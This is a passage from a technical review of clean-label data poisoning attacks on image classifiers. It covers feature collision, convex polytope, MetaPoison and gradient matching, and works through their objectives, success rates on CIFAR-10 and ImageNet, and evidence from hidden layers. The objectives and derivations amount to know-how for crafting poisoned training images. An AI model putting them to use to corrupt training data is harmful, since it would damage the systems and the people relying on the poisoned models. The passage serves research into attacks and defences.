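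The target can also move without any collision. Huang and colleagues recreated the fine-tuning experiment as closely as they could, with 30 targets for each of two pairs of classes. They made the poisons with MetaPoison, their two-step look-ahead method, which is not designed to match the target's features. The attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and needed no blending. In a successful attack with five poisons, none of the poisons had features close to the target's, but fine-tuning still moved the target across the boundary. A collision is therefore one way to align the poisons' gradients with the target's, but apparently not the most efficient way.

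### Surrounding the target at several depths

Zhu and colleagues took another approach to end-to-end fine-tuning. Their convex polytope attack surrounds the target with poisons in the penultimate layer, which suffices only if the features stay roughly where they were. In the multi-layer version, they divide each stand-in network into blocks at its pooling layers, where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. They then apply the same condition at the end of each block. Writing h_l for the features at the end of block l, the attacker minimises

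Σ_l ||h_l(t) − Σ_j c_{l,j} h_l(p_j)||² / ||h_l(t)||²

summed over all the stand-in networks. Each depth has its own convex combination, with weights c_{l,j}, so the target can be a different mixture of the poisons in each block. Pixel changes stay within a fixed limit, and the poisons need no overlay of the target.

A condition at a lower layer can survive some retraining above it. Suppose that h_l(t) = Σ_j c_j h_l(p_j) holds exactly, and that the victim replaces the weights and constants of the next layer with any others, W′ and b′. Because the c_j add up to one,

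W′h_l(t) + b′ = Σ_j c_j (W′h_l(p_j) + b′)

so the target is still the same mixture of the poisons after the weighted sums. The nonlinear function then preserves the relation in every unit where the sums for all the poisons are positive, or where none is. In the remaining units, a function that replaces negative values with zero gives the target at most the mixture of the poisons' outputs. The relation weakens as it passes through more layers, and retraining below layer l can destroy it at the source. A shallow condition has fewer trainable layers beneath it but more nonlinear layers above it, which is a reason to impose conditions at several depths.

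As in their last-layer tests, Zhu and colleagues used poisoned ships, target frogs and 500 training images, but this time with 12 stand-in networks of four designs and victims that fine-tuned every layer. When the attackers applied the condition only to the penultimate layer, almost no attacks succeeded. When they applied it at several depths, more than 60% succeeded against each of the four stand-in designs, even though the victims' random weights differed from the stand-ins'.

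Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of last-layer poisons to network capacity, roughly the range of functions a network can fit. A larger network that generalises well can learn to tell the poisons from the target, because the poisons all come from one class and the target from another. They think imposing the condition at shallower depths helps because the lower blocks act as a weaker network, which is less able to separate the two.

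The best evidence for this account is a comparison of two related designs. Last-layer poisons never succeeded against the 50-layer ResNet50, which was among the stand-ins, and succeeded most often against the 18-layer ResNet18, which wasn't one of them. If the attacker's familiarity with a design explained the results, ResNet50 would have been the more vulnerable of the two. But nearly all the rates were close to zero, so a handful of the 50 targets could change which network looked most vulnerable. Zhu and colleagues also compared ready-made designs, which differ in more than capacity. A cleaner test would change the width or depth of one design and keep its training and its accuracy on clean images as similar as possible.

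Zhu and colleagues give capacity a different role in last-layer retraining. When the stand-ins and the victim shared no training images, poisons transferred better to some of the larger networks, and they suggested that those networks overfit more. Both effects are possible, since extra capacity can help a network separate the poisons only if the lower layers can train. But because capacity could explain either result, testing the explanation requires an independent measurement of what the network learned.

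The multi-layer result shows at least that high capacity is not enough to protect a network. Attacks on ResNet50 went from never succeeding to succeeding more than 60% of the time because the poisons' relation to the target changed below the penultimate layer, while the network's capacity stayed the same. This fits the layer-by-layer sum of gradients, in which a step on a poison affects the target more when their activations at lower layers are similar. It also fits Zhu and colleagues' idea that the shallower blocks serve as weaker stand-in networks. Comparing poisons matched to the target at one intermediate depth with poisons matched at several would help to tell the two explanations apart.

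The attack still depended heavily on knowing the target's design. Multi-layer poisons rarely succeeded against GoogLeNet, which was not among the stand-ins and processes its input through parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its structure differs too much from the stand-ins' for the arrangement of poisons to survive retraining. The poisons have to transfer to unfamiliar features at first and then keep their arrangement while those features change.

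More recent work has done little to check these results. Xu and colleagues tested feature collision only on frozen features and left out the convex polytope attack because one run took more than an hour on a graphics processor, compared with 40 seconds for feature collision. *SAGE* tests feature collision only under transfer learning and uses gradient matching for networks trained from scratch. The success rates for collision and polytope poisons under end-to-end fine-tuning therefore still come mainly from experiments done between 2018 and 2021 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

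## How poisons steer a network trained from scratch

A network trained from scratch starts with no useful features for a poison to collide with, and a collision that the attacker produces in a stand-in network does not carry over. A small pixel change e moves the base image's features by roughly Je, where J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The attacker picks e so that Je closes the gap to the target's features in the stand-in network. The victim's network has a different J, so the same e changes the features differently. Even if the two images' features did coincide during training, further training of every layer would separate them again, as it did with a single poison in fine-tuning.

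The attacker knows that each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on the training examples, whatever the starting weights are. Two attacks from 2020 rely on this to choose poisons for their effect on the weights, and they put no condition on the features.

### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, simulates a short stretch of the victim's training. It starts from the weights θ_0 of a partly trained stand-in network and takes two steps of size α on data that include the poisons:

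θ_1 = θ_0 − α∇L(θ_0)

θ_2 = θ_1 − α∇L(θ_1)

Here L is the training loss, and L_adv is the adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target with the label the attacker wants. The attacker computes how L_adv(θ_2) changes with each pixel of each poison, adjusts the pixels to lower this loss, and repeats.

For a look-ahead of one step, the first-order relation between gradients described earlier becomes

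L_adv(θ_1) ≈ L_adv(θ_0) − α ∇L_adv(θ_0)·∇L(θ_0)

so the attacker lowers the adversarial loss by making the training gradient point the same way as the adversarial gradient. The second step also takes account of how the first one changed the gradients. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with a single step were inferior, while anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well.

Poisons made on one stand-in network were ineffective against newly trained victims because they fitted the weights that network had when they were made. MetaPoison therefore averages the adversarial loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. Each time it adjusts the poisons, it trains each network a little further on clean data, and it restarts a network from new random weights when that network reaches the last stage. Leaving out the restarts reduced the average success rate over 100 victims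 only from 60% to 51%, so using many networks matters more than restarting them.

Two training steps are far too few to change the target's predicted label. Huang and colleagues measured the adversarial loss as the margin by which the strongest other class outscores the poison class, which turns negative when the attack succeeds. In a test with poisoned frogs and a target airplane, this margin fell from about 9 to about 4 in the stand-in networks and then levelled off. The victim networks still mislabeled the airplane, because the small push recurs throughout training.

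Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three poisoning levels, with a bird as the target and dogs as the poisons. The poisons' effect built up during training. All the networks started with roughly the same lead for "bird" over "dog". Without poisons, the lead grew to about 12. With 5% of the data poisoned, it fell to about −6. With 0.5% poisoned, it stayed near zero, ending above zero in some networks and below it in others.

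The poisons do not seem to depend on one another. When Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and gave victims a random 500 of them, the attack worked better than with 500 poisons made as a set. We would expect this if each poison adds its own change to the weights. The published success rates for smaller budgets also come from poisons drawn from a common set of 5,000. The CIFAR-10 training set has only 5,000 dogs, so the attacker had to work on all of them to produce the 500 that went into the data. An attacker who can prepare only 500 images might do somewhat worse than these rates.

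### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues kept the first-order idea but dropped the simulated training. Their attack, gradient matching, is one of three clean-label attacks that *SAGE* still uses as representative in 2026. It takes one clean, trained network, holds its weights fixed, and alters the poisons to maximise the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the adversarial loss and the sum of the poisons' gradients. If the poisons' average gradient equalled the adversarial gradient at every set of weights the victim passes through, training on the poisons would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled target. That is infeasible, partly because the lengths of gradients vary dramatically during training, so the attack matches only their direction.

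Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the target's gradient, so a single poison's gradient can point in a very different direction. The bullseye attack on frozen features allows individual poisons the same freedom. Matching only the gradients' direction worked better than matching both direction and length, with a success rate of 91% on a ResNet-18 compared with 61%.

Geiping and colleagues give conditions under which ordinary training on the poisoned data lowers the adversarial loss. Let γ_k be the angle between ∇L_adv and ∇L at step k. Their proposition assumes that

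- L_adv has a lower bound, and its gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant M, meaning that the gradient changes by at most M times the change in the weights
- the victim uses plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with step sizes α_k
- for some fixed β below 1, α_k M < β cos γ_k ||∇L_adv(θ_k)|| / ||∇L(θ_k)||

Then L_adv falls at every step. (The published statement has the ratio of the two lengths upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it this way up.) The reason is a standard inequality for functions of this kind:

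L_adv(θ_{k+1}) ≤ L_adv(θ_k) − α_k cos γ_k ||∇L_adv(θ_k)|| ||∇L(θ_k)|| + α_k² M ||∇L(θ_k)||²

The third condition makes the last term smaller than the one before it. It also requires cos γ_k to be positive, so the two gradients must be less than 90 degrees apart.

The proposition also states that if cos γ_k stays above some positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of L_adv tends to zero. This needs a further assumption. Suppose there is a single weight θ, the training loss is θ²/2, and the adversarial loss equals θ for positive θ and levels off smoothly below zero. Starting from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.5, training halves θ at every step. The two gradients always point the same way and all the conditions hold with M = 1, yet the gradient of the adversarial loss stays at 1. The training gradient shrinks to zero before the adversarial loss reaches its minimum. The published proof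 does not cover this case because it assumes each step is close to the largest size the condition allows. The case is realistic, since a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no training gradient.

Even a falling adversarial loss does not guarantee a wrong label. The target is sure to get the attacker's label once L_adv is below ln 2, about 0.69, because that label then has a probability above one half. The proposition does not guarantee that training reaches this threshold. It also holds only if the gradients stay aligned at every set of weights the victim passes through, whereas the attacker has aligned them at one set of weights in another network.

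Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment in a ResNet-18 during training. Early on, the adversarial gradient and the average training gradient pointed in broadly the same direction with or without poisons. The cosine between them then turned negative in the clean network, so further training protected the target, but stayed positive throughout training in the poisoned one. The values were small because many batches contained one poison or none, but their sign determines whether the adversarial loss tends to fall or rise.

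### Resemblance at any depth

Both attacks work through the dot product of the gradients for a poison z and the mislabelled target t. As in fine-tuning, it splits into one term per layer, and the terms show where in the network a poison can act. In a fully connected layer, let h_j be the incoming activations and δ_i the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum in unit i. Backpropagation computes these derivatives from the top layer down, and they are the layer's backpropagated errors. The gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i is the product δ_i h_j. Multiplying the gradients of the two examples and adding over all the weights in the layer gives

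Σ_ij δ_i(z) h_j(z) δ_i(t) h_j(t) = (Σ_i δ_i(z) δ_i(t)) (Σ_j h_j(z) h_j(t))

The layer therefore contributes the similarity of the errors multiplied by the similarity of the incoming activations. The constants add the similarity of the errors once more, which is the "+1" in the formula for fine-tuning. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, derived the same sum over layers for a method that gives training examples more weight when their gradients agree with those of a small set of trusted examples.

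One training step at the final layer shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are two classes, airplane and frog, and no bias terms. The poison has features (1, 0.5), and the network gives it a probability of 0.8 of being an airplane. The target has features (0.8, 0.6) and a probability of 0.9. With the label "frog" for both, the errors for the two class scores are (0.8, −0.8) for the poison and (0.9, −0.9) for the target. The dot product of the two feature vectors is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the dot product of the two error vectors is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the poison lowers the adversarial loss, to first order, by 0.1 × 1.1 × 1.44 = 0.158.

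The exact result is close to this. The step lowers the target's airplane score by 0.088 and raises its frog score by the same amount. Airplane's lead over frog shrinks from ln 9 = 2.197 to 2.021, and the adversarial loss falls from 2.303 to 2.146, a drop of 0.157.

Now suppose the features are far apart, (2, 0.2) for the poison and (0.2, 2) for the target, with the same probabilities as before. The final layer's term is 1.44 × 0.8 = 1.15. The weight vectors for airplane and frog must differ by about (0.59, 1.04) to give these probabilities. The error that reaches the layer below is this difference times 0.8 for the poison and 0.9 for the target, so the two errors have a dot product of 1.03. If the activations entering that layer have a dot product of 3, the layer contributes 3.1, more than twice as much as the final one. The poison then moves the target mainly because the two images have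 similar activations entering the lower layer.

A poison can thus steer the target by resembling it at any layer, provided the errors there also agree. This fits Huang and colleagues' pictures of hidden layers, in which successful poisons do not collide with the target. The effect is limited in networks that replace negative activations with zero. If no unit in a layer is active for both images, the dot product of their activations there is zero, and so is the dot product of the errors that pass down through that layer's units. The layers below can still contribute.

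*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related dot product to define how similar two inputs are to a network. This dot product uses gradients of the network's output instead of its loss, and measures how much a step that changes the output for one input also changes it for the other. The paper proves that if every connection in a network has its own weight, two inputs with identical gradients must have identical activations in every unit that affects the output. A perfect match would therefore be a collision in all layers at once. Gradient matching doesn't need a perfect match, because any positive dot product lowers the adversarial loss if the step is small enough.

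In a convolutional layer, the same weights apply at every position in the image, and their gradient is a sum over positions. The layer's contribution then compares every position in the poison with every position in the target:

Σ_{p,q} (δ_p(z)·δ_q(t)) (h_p(z)·h_q(t))

where h_p is the patch of activations that the filter reads at position p. A pattern in one corner of the frog can match a similar pattern in the middle of the airplane. As Charpiat and colleagues point out, similar gradients no longer imply similar activations in such a layer, only similar averages over the image, weighted by their effect on the output. Matching gradients is therefore a looser requirement for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones.

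As in fine-tuning, a poison loses influence once the network fits it. When the network gives it a 0.99 probability of being a frog, its errors have shrunk from 0.8 to 0.01. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) derives that, for two examples with different labels, the dot product of their final-layer errors shrinks quadratically as the network becomes confident of both. For a poison and the target, the decline is only linear, because the target keeps a large error for the label "frog" until the attack succeeds. The clean airplanes, which push the other way, also lose influence once the network fits them.

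Huang and colleagues also ran an attack that feature collision cannot perform. They altered birds in the training set so that a target bird would get any label except "bird". A training step on a poison labelled "bird" raises the bird score, which the attacker wants to lower, so the poison's and target's errors at the final layer have a negative dot product. If the features are never negative, the final layer's term can only favour the target's true class, so any change towards another class has to come from the layers below. All 20 victim networks mislabelled the target bird, and 19 of 20 mislabelled an airplane in the same kind of attack. But the budget was 10% of CIFAR-10, which is the whole bird class. The victims never trained on an unaltered bird, which may partly explain why they failed to recognise one.

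### How often the attacks succeed

To test MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues used poisoned dog images to target the first ten birds in the CIFAR-10 test set, and poisoned frog images to target the first ten airplanes. They trained six networks from scratch for each target, or 60 per pair of classes. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the success rate was between 40% and 90%, depending on the network design and the pair of classes. It fell most steeply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%. Feature-collision poisons, which they tried with dogs and birds, never succeeded.

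These victims trained without random flips and crops. Adding them reduced MetaPoison's success somewhat, but not substantially. Poisons made on a ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time against two other designs, but poisons made on a VGG13 did much worse against the ResNet20. Huang and colleagues also uploaded their poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains an image classifier without revealing its design, and had it train two models for each of the ten birds. At a budget of 0.5%, just over 15% of the attacks succeeded. That is only a handful of successes among 20 models, but it shows that the attack can work on a system the attacker knows nothing about.

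Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Gradient matching took less than four hours, because it needs only one trained network and computes gradients only for the poisons. The researchers tested gradient matching on ten random pairs of target and poison class, training one network per pair. They report that it worked reliably when 0.1% of the images were altered. With 0.05% altered and pixel changes of at most 8 steps out of 255, the attack still succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18.

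A budget of 0.1% of ImageNet is about the size of one class, since the dataset has 1,000 classes. An attacker who puts all the poisons in one class, as Geiping and colleagues did, therefore has to alter nearly every image in it. In CIFAR-10, the usual 1% is a tenth of a class, so the ImageNet attack needed control over a larger share of a class than the CIFAR-10 attacks did. However, it did not need every poison to reach the victim. When Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the training set, poisons included, all five attacks they tried still succeeded. With 70% removed, three of the five did.

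They also tried Google's service, with 0.1% of ImageNet altered and a pixel limit of 32. The attacker's label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs but came first in only one, which counts as one success in five by the usual definition. All five runs used the same target.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 complicates the claim that feature collision fails against networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues kept their own procedure, including simulated flips and crops, and changed only the quantity the attacker optimises. They also ran the original MetaPoison. They measured each rate on ten targets, with eight networks per target and a budget of 1%.

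| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

Feature collision worked about half the time on the shallow network and almost never on the deeper one. Depth may not be the only reason, because the pixel limit was 32 for the six-layer network (16 for MetaPoison) and 16 for the ResNet-18. A larger change lets a poison look more like the target, which would also make the two images more alike in the lower layers. Judging by the layer-by-layer sum, such poisons could align the gradients as a side effect. Testing both networks under the same pixel limit would show how much of the difference is due to depth.

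Poisons made without simulated flips and crops succeeded every time against a ResNet-18 that didn't flip or crop its training images, but only 33% of the time against one that did. Simulating flips and crops when making the poisons raised that 33% to 91%.

Gradient matching did less well in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which limited the change to each pixel to 8. It succeeded 45% of the time against a ResNet-18, the design used to make the poisons, and 8% of the time against a VGG11. Making the poisons on six networks of three designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. Feature collision and the convex polytope attack succeeded at most 3% of the time on every design.

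Adding targets lowers the attack's success rate against each one, as one would expect if the poisons have to supply a gradient for every target. With the poison budget fixed at 1%, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Raising the budget to 6% for a single target left the success rate at 90%.

### Luck and the choice of target

The randomness in training can decide whether an attack succeeds. Huang and colleagues made six sets of 500 poison dog images for the same target bird, starting each set from different random numbers, and trained 300 networks on each set. The distribution of the adversarial loss was almost identical across the six sets, so the method of making poisons is stable. But each distribution was centred on zero, and about half of the networks labelled the bird "dog". Networks trained on the same set differed only in their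 starting weights and the order of the examples.

Success also depends on the target. Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog images to attack 20 airplane images, and the success rate varied widely among them. They also tried all 100 combinations of true class and poison class on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and the attack could succeed in every one. Trucks were the hardest to get misclassified and frogs the easiest. They concluded that the particular target image matters more than the pair of classes.

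For a fixed number of training runs, an experiment estimates the average success rate more precisely with more targets and fewer networks per target. Suppose the average is 79%, as in the 900 attacks by Xu and colleagues, and the rates of individual targets have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Training eight networks for each of ten targets then gives a standard error of about 10 points. Training one network for each of eighty targets takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of less than 5 points. Geiping and colleagues report standard errors of up to 13 points for their ten targets, so their comparisons can establish only large differences between attacks.

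In the September 2026 revision of their 2025 study, Xu and colleagues measured how consistently clean networks classify an image correctly. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of correct labels across 100 networks and 40 passes through the data. They then used gradient matching to attack the 50 highest-scoring and the 50 lowest-scoring images of each class. They used each of the nine other classes as the poison class and ran each attack on eight networks, for a total of 72,000 runs.

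Three cars illustrate the range. Clean networks labelled the first correctly 99.9% of the time during training, and attacks on it succeeded in 22% of cases. For the second, the figures were 68% and 90%. For the third, they were 3% and 99%, so most of these attacks only replaced one error with another. Across the experiment, a clean network already gave the target the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and poison class. Xu and colleagues left these combinations out when they compared poison classes. If the comparison of steady and wavering images still includes them, they account for part of that gap.

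The measure separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. A variant that counts how often the most frequent prediction occurs, and so does not need the true label, had a correlation of −0.10, which is not clearly different from zero with 200 images. Xu and colleagues call both measures reliable, but for gradient matching they are reliable only at the extremes. For the bullseye attack, the correlations were stronger, at −0.51 and −0.39.

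The difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring targets can nearly offset a large difference in budget. Xu and colleagues attacked the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.1% succeeded 70% of the time against the low-scoring images. Against the high-scoring ones, a budget of 5% succeeded 73% of the time, only nine points more than a budget of 1%. Dogs are easy to attack, and at a budget of 1% the success rates were 96% for high-scoring images and 99% for low-scoring ones. At 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%.

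Two further measures take the poison class into account. One is the size of the single gradient step described earlier, which Xu and colleagues call the poisoning distance. The other is a lower bound on the budget. Training can settle at a given set of weights only if the gradients of the poisons and the clean data cancel there, and a theorem from earlier work uses this condition to calculate the minimum share of poisons needed. Xu and colleagues apply it to the weights that the single gradient step produces. For each true class, they compared the poison classes with the highest and lowest success rates. Each measure ranked the two correctly in eight of the ten classes, but both misranked them for horses. The average bounds were all below 0.4%, and their standard deviations were mostly larger than the averages, so the bound is of little use for judging any one target.

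The predictions held for a different network design, VGG-13, but not for a harder dataset, TinyImageNet. There, gradient matching with one of the two poison classes tested succeeded 66% of the time against the images that clean networks had labelled most steadily and 25% of the time against those labelled least steadily. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was the reverse. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks underfitted TinyImageNet, which has only 500 images per class, so their predictions during training were too noisy to be useful.

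## What hidden layers show about whether poisons imitate the target

MetaPoison and gradient matching do not constrain the poisons' features, but their poisons may still resemble the target in some hidden layer. Huang and colleagues published pictures of the features in networks they had attacked with MetaPoison, covering fine-tuning, successive stages of training from scratch, and successive layers of a trained network. They took the pictures from training from scratch as signs that the poisons imitate the target, although their fine-tuning pictures show no imitation in the penultimate layer.

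### Fine-tuning with five poisons

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning pictures show the penultimate layer before and after a successful attack with five poisons. The horizontal axis joins the centroids of the two classes, and the vertical axis comes from the final classifier's weights. Before fine-tuning, the poisons are neither near the target nor in the region of its true class. After fine-tuning, the target has crossed the boundary into the poison class.

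The picture from before fine-tuning is valuable because the network had not yet trained on the poisons, so their positions depend only on the images' content and the pretrained weights. The picture is also strong evidence against a collision, because projecting two images onto a plane can shorten the distance between them but cannot lengthen it. Images that are far apart in the plane are therefore at least as far apart in the full feature space.

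Huang and colleagues concluded that the retrained layers push the target towards the poison class through some mechanism other than collision. They doubted that people could easily interpret this mechanism, since an optimiser had found it. They also pointed out that a defence might miss such poisons if it compares each training image with its neighbours in feature space.

The poisons could still resemble the target in lower layers, which these pictures do not cover. The attacker also knew the victim's exact starting weights and could fit the poisons to them. Poisons for a network trained from scratch have to work on weights the attacker has never seen, so they may depend more on a resemblance to the target that many networks would respond to.

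### Training from scratch with fifty poisons

Huang and colleagues plotted the penultimate layer's activations at several epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) for a successful attack with 50 poisons on a network trained from scratch. At epoch 0, the target's true class and the poison class are poorly separated. Training then separates the classes, but the target moves steadily out of its true class and is in the poison class by epoch 199. The poisons lie towards the side of the poison class that faces the true class.

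The target could drift away from its true class even if the network had the capacity to separate it from the poisons, because the target is not in the training set and keeping it with its true class does not lower the training loss. Huang and colleagues instead suggest that the poisons have become so similar to the target that the network no longer has the capacity to separate them. One way to check would be to add the target to the poisoned training set with its correct label. If the network then labelled both the target and the poisons correctly, it had enough capacity.

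The poisons' position near the true class may not mean that they imitate the target, because images that are hard to fit tend to lie close to the decision boundary. An alteration could make a dog harder to recognise as a dog without making it any more like the target bird. Comparing the poisons with clean images that the network fits equally poorly would help to separate this effect from imitation.

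### The trained network, layer by layer

The layer pictures come from a network at epoch 199 of training, again after a successful attack with 50 poisons. The network has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by the classifier, so conv5 is the last hidden layer.

The true class and the poison class overlap heavily at conv1 and separate more in deeper layers. In the early layers, the poisons are in the region of the true class, and they join the clean images that share their label only at conv5. The target also stays with its true class until conv5, where it moves to the poison class. Even at conv5, the poisons are closer to the true class than the centroid of the poison class is.

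Huang and colleagues conclude from this that the poisons resemble the target at every level, from the edges and colour patches that conv1 detects to the more abstract features in conv5. They also conclude that the alterations take on the target's higher-level features rather than its lower-level ones, because neither the poisons nor the target crosses to the other class until the last layer. They add that such a late switch might one day help a defender recognise a poisoned target. This would work only if the ordinary mistakes of clean networks didn't show the same late switch.

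Taken literally, the two conclusions conflict, because one includes the lower-level features and the other excludes them. Weaker versions of both could be true. Photographs of dogs and birds already share many edges and colours, so the poisons might resemble the target at every level even if the alteration produced only the higher-level resemblance. To check this, we would need to know where each poison's base image would have been, but the pictures do not include the base images.

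The late switch is poor evidence that the poisons imitate the target's higher-level features. If they did, they should differ most from ordinary images of their class in the later layers, but in the pictures they rejoin those images in the last layer.

Neither conclusion fits the fine-tuning pictures well. Higher-level features should appear in the penultimate layer, but before fine-tuning the poisons did not resemble the target there. The conclusions might hold only for poisons made for training from scratch. There were ten times as many of these, and the attacker could alter them more freely. In fine-tuning, MetaPoison could only add a small change to each pixel. For training from scratch, it could also recolour an image slightly by replacing each colour with a nearby one. Recolouring could shift a poison's activations at conv1, where filters respond to colour patches, without giving the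 poison anything specific to the target.

### How far the layer pictures can be trusted

The layer pictures cover only one kind of attack on one small network, in a case where it succeeded. Huang and colleagues found that success varied widely among target images of the same class, so a single target may not be typical.

The pictures of the early layers are also hard to interpret. At conv1 the two classes overlap, so a poison in the region of the true class is in much the same place as a clean image of its own class. The plane also leaves out most of a convolutional layer's many directions, so images that are close together in the plane may be far apart in the others. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al.) describes a similar six-layer network whose first layer has 64 channels, which makes 65,536 activations at 32 × 32 positions.

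It is also unclear what the vertical axis shows for conv1 to conv4. Huang and colleagues state that they used the same projection at every layer, but the vertical axis requires the final classifier's weights, which apply only to the output of conv5. The published description does not explain what replaced them in the earlier layers. The horizontal axis is still well defined, because every layer has two class centroids, and the claim that the poisons lie on the side of the true class needs only this axis.

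But the horizontal axis measures likeness to a class, so a poison could move along it by acquiring features that birds in general share, without becoming more like the particular bird the attacker chose. The pictures therefore cannot show that the poisons imitate the target itself.

Huang and colleagues used the first images of the poison class in the dataset as base images, rather than choosing ones that resembled the target. The clean images of that class therefore give a rough idea of where the unaltered base images would lie, so the absence of the base images matters less than it might. This makes the middle layers the best evidence for imitation in the set, because the classes have begun to separate there and the poisons are still on the opposite side from the clean images with the same label.

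### Late layers may only be fitting the labels

What happens at conv5 has a rival explanation. Only a linear classifier follows the penultimate layer, so to label a poison correctly, the network has to place it on the poison class's side of the boundary in that layer, but training does not require this any earlier. Any hard-to-recognise training image, such as a blurred dog or a bird with the wrong label, could therefore join its labelled class only at the end.

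*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks, supports this. It argues that training moves every example with a given label towards that class's average features before the final classifier, even when the label is wrong. Its evidence comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. If the same happens with clean-label poisons, their position at conv5 reveals their label but little about what the attacker added to the images.

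The target has no label in the training set, so label fitting cannot by itself explain why the target moves towards the poison class. Something must link the target to the poisons, but their activations need not be unusually similar, because each layer's effect on the target also depends on how well their backpropagated errors agree. Altering a poison could align these errors while leaving its activations close to those of the base image. The target would then move towards the poison class without the poison visibly imitating it.

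The two explanations are compatible, however. Shafahi and colleagues compared training on collision poisons to adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist alterations by training on altered images with their correct labels. A poisoned frog is a frog image altered so that a clean network would label it as an airplane. Training on it as a frog makes the network more robust to that alteration, but as a side effect the network also labels the unaltered airplane as a frog. In this account, the poison carries features of the target, and fitting the poison's label changes the class those features indicate.

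### Measuring imitation at each layer

Distances in the full space of activations would test imitation better than positions in a plane. Let μ_l be the average activations at layer l of the clean images of the poison class. For a poison or its base image x, define

R_l(x) = ||h_l(x) − h_l(t)|| / ||h_l(x) − μ_l||

This is the distance to the target divided by the distance to the centroid of the image's own class. The ratio has no units, so it can be compared across layers whose activations differ in number and scale. If a poison has a lower ratio than its unaltered base image at some layer, the alteration has moved it towards the target relative to its own class.

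The average μ_l should leave out the poisons, because they can make up much of a class. With a 4% poisoning budget on CIFAR-10, 2,000 of the 5,000 images labeled as the poison class are poisons.

A ratio of 1 has no special meaning. Suppose the images of each class scatter independently around their centroid with a mean squared distance of s², and the two centroids are a distance D apart. A base image's squared distance to its centroid then averages s², and its squared distance to the target averages 2s² + D², so the ratio is roughly √(2 + D²/s²). Even for an image that has nothing to do with the attack, the ratio is about 1.4 where the classes overlap and rises with depth as they separate.

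The table uses invented values to illustrate how the explanations differ. The base image's values follow from the formula, with D/s rising from 0.3 at conv1 to 3 at conv5. The other columns assume the poison is actually nearer to the target wherever its ratio is lower than the base image's.

| Layer | Base image | Poison that imitates at every level | Poison that imitates only higher-level features | Poison that does not imitate |
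|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| conv2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| conv3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| conv4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| conv5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

These values come from a clean network that has the same design as the victim but has never trained on the poisons. It has not learned to fit the poisons' labels, so any difference it shows between a poison and its base image must come from the alteration. Repeating the measurement in the victim network would show what training on the poisons changed.

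Measuring distances only in the victim network could be misleading. By conv5 the target has moved into the poison class, so its distance to every image in that class has probably shrunk, and even an ordinary dog image would seem to imitate the target bird. The base image is also an imperfect control, because the victim has trained on the poison but not on the base image. A fairer control would be images altered randomly by the same amount as the poisons and included in the training data with their usual labels.

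The ratio can also fall when an image moves away from the target. Suppose a base image is 1 unit from its centroid and 4 units from the target, so its ratio is 4. If an alteration moves it 3 units perpendicular to the directions of both points, it ends up √10 (about 3.2) units from its centroid and 5 from the target, and its ratio drops to about 1.6. An experimenter should therefore report the distance to the target as well as the ratio.

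To test whether a poison imitates the target or the target's class, one could replace the target in the formula with other images of the true class. If the poison has moved as close to them as to the target, it is imitating the class. In convolutional layers, comparing the average activation of each channel would also help, because a position-by-position comparison would miss patterns that the two images share in different places.

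When Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same poisons, only about half of the networks mislabelled the target. Comparing the ratios between the networks that mislabelled it and those that did not would hold the images constant. If the poisons are closer to the target in the networks that mislabelled it, and this difference already appears in the middle layers early in training, that would favour imitation as part of the mechanism.

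Even then, the likeness might be a by-product of the attack. A more direct test is to make poisons under a penalty that keeps their activations in chosen layers close to those of their base images. If the attack still works as well, it does not need imitation in those layers. If it fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the penalty also restricts other ways of aligning the gradients.

### Evidence from other attacks

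Few studies since MetaPoison have measured triggerless poisons below the penultimate layer. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) came closest in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, which studied feature collision, bullseye and gradient-matching poisons in transfer learning. They passed each training image through a frozen pretrained network and recorded the mean and variance of every channel at each batch-normalisation layer. These layers rescale activations and occur throughout the network. They recorded the same statistics for each class as a whole, and treated an image as suspicious if its statistics were closer to those of another class than to those of its own.

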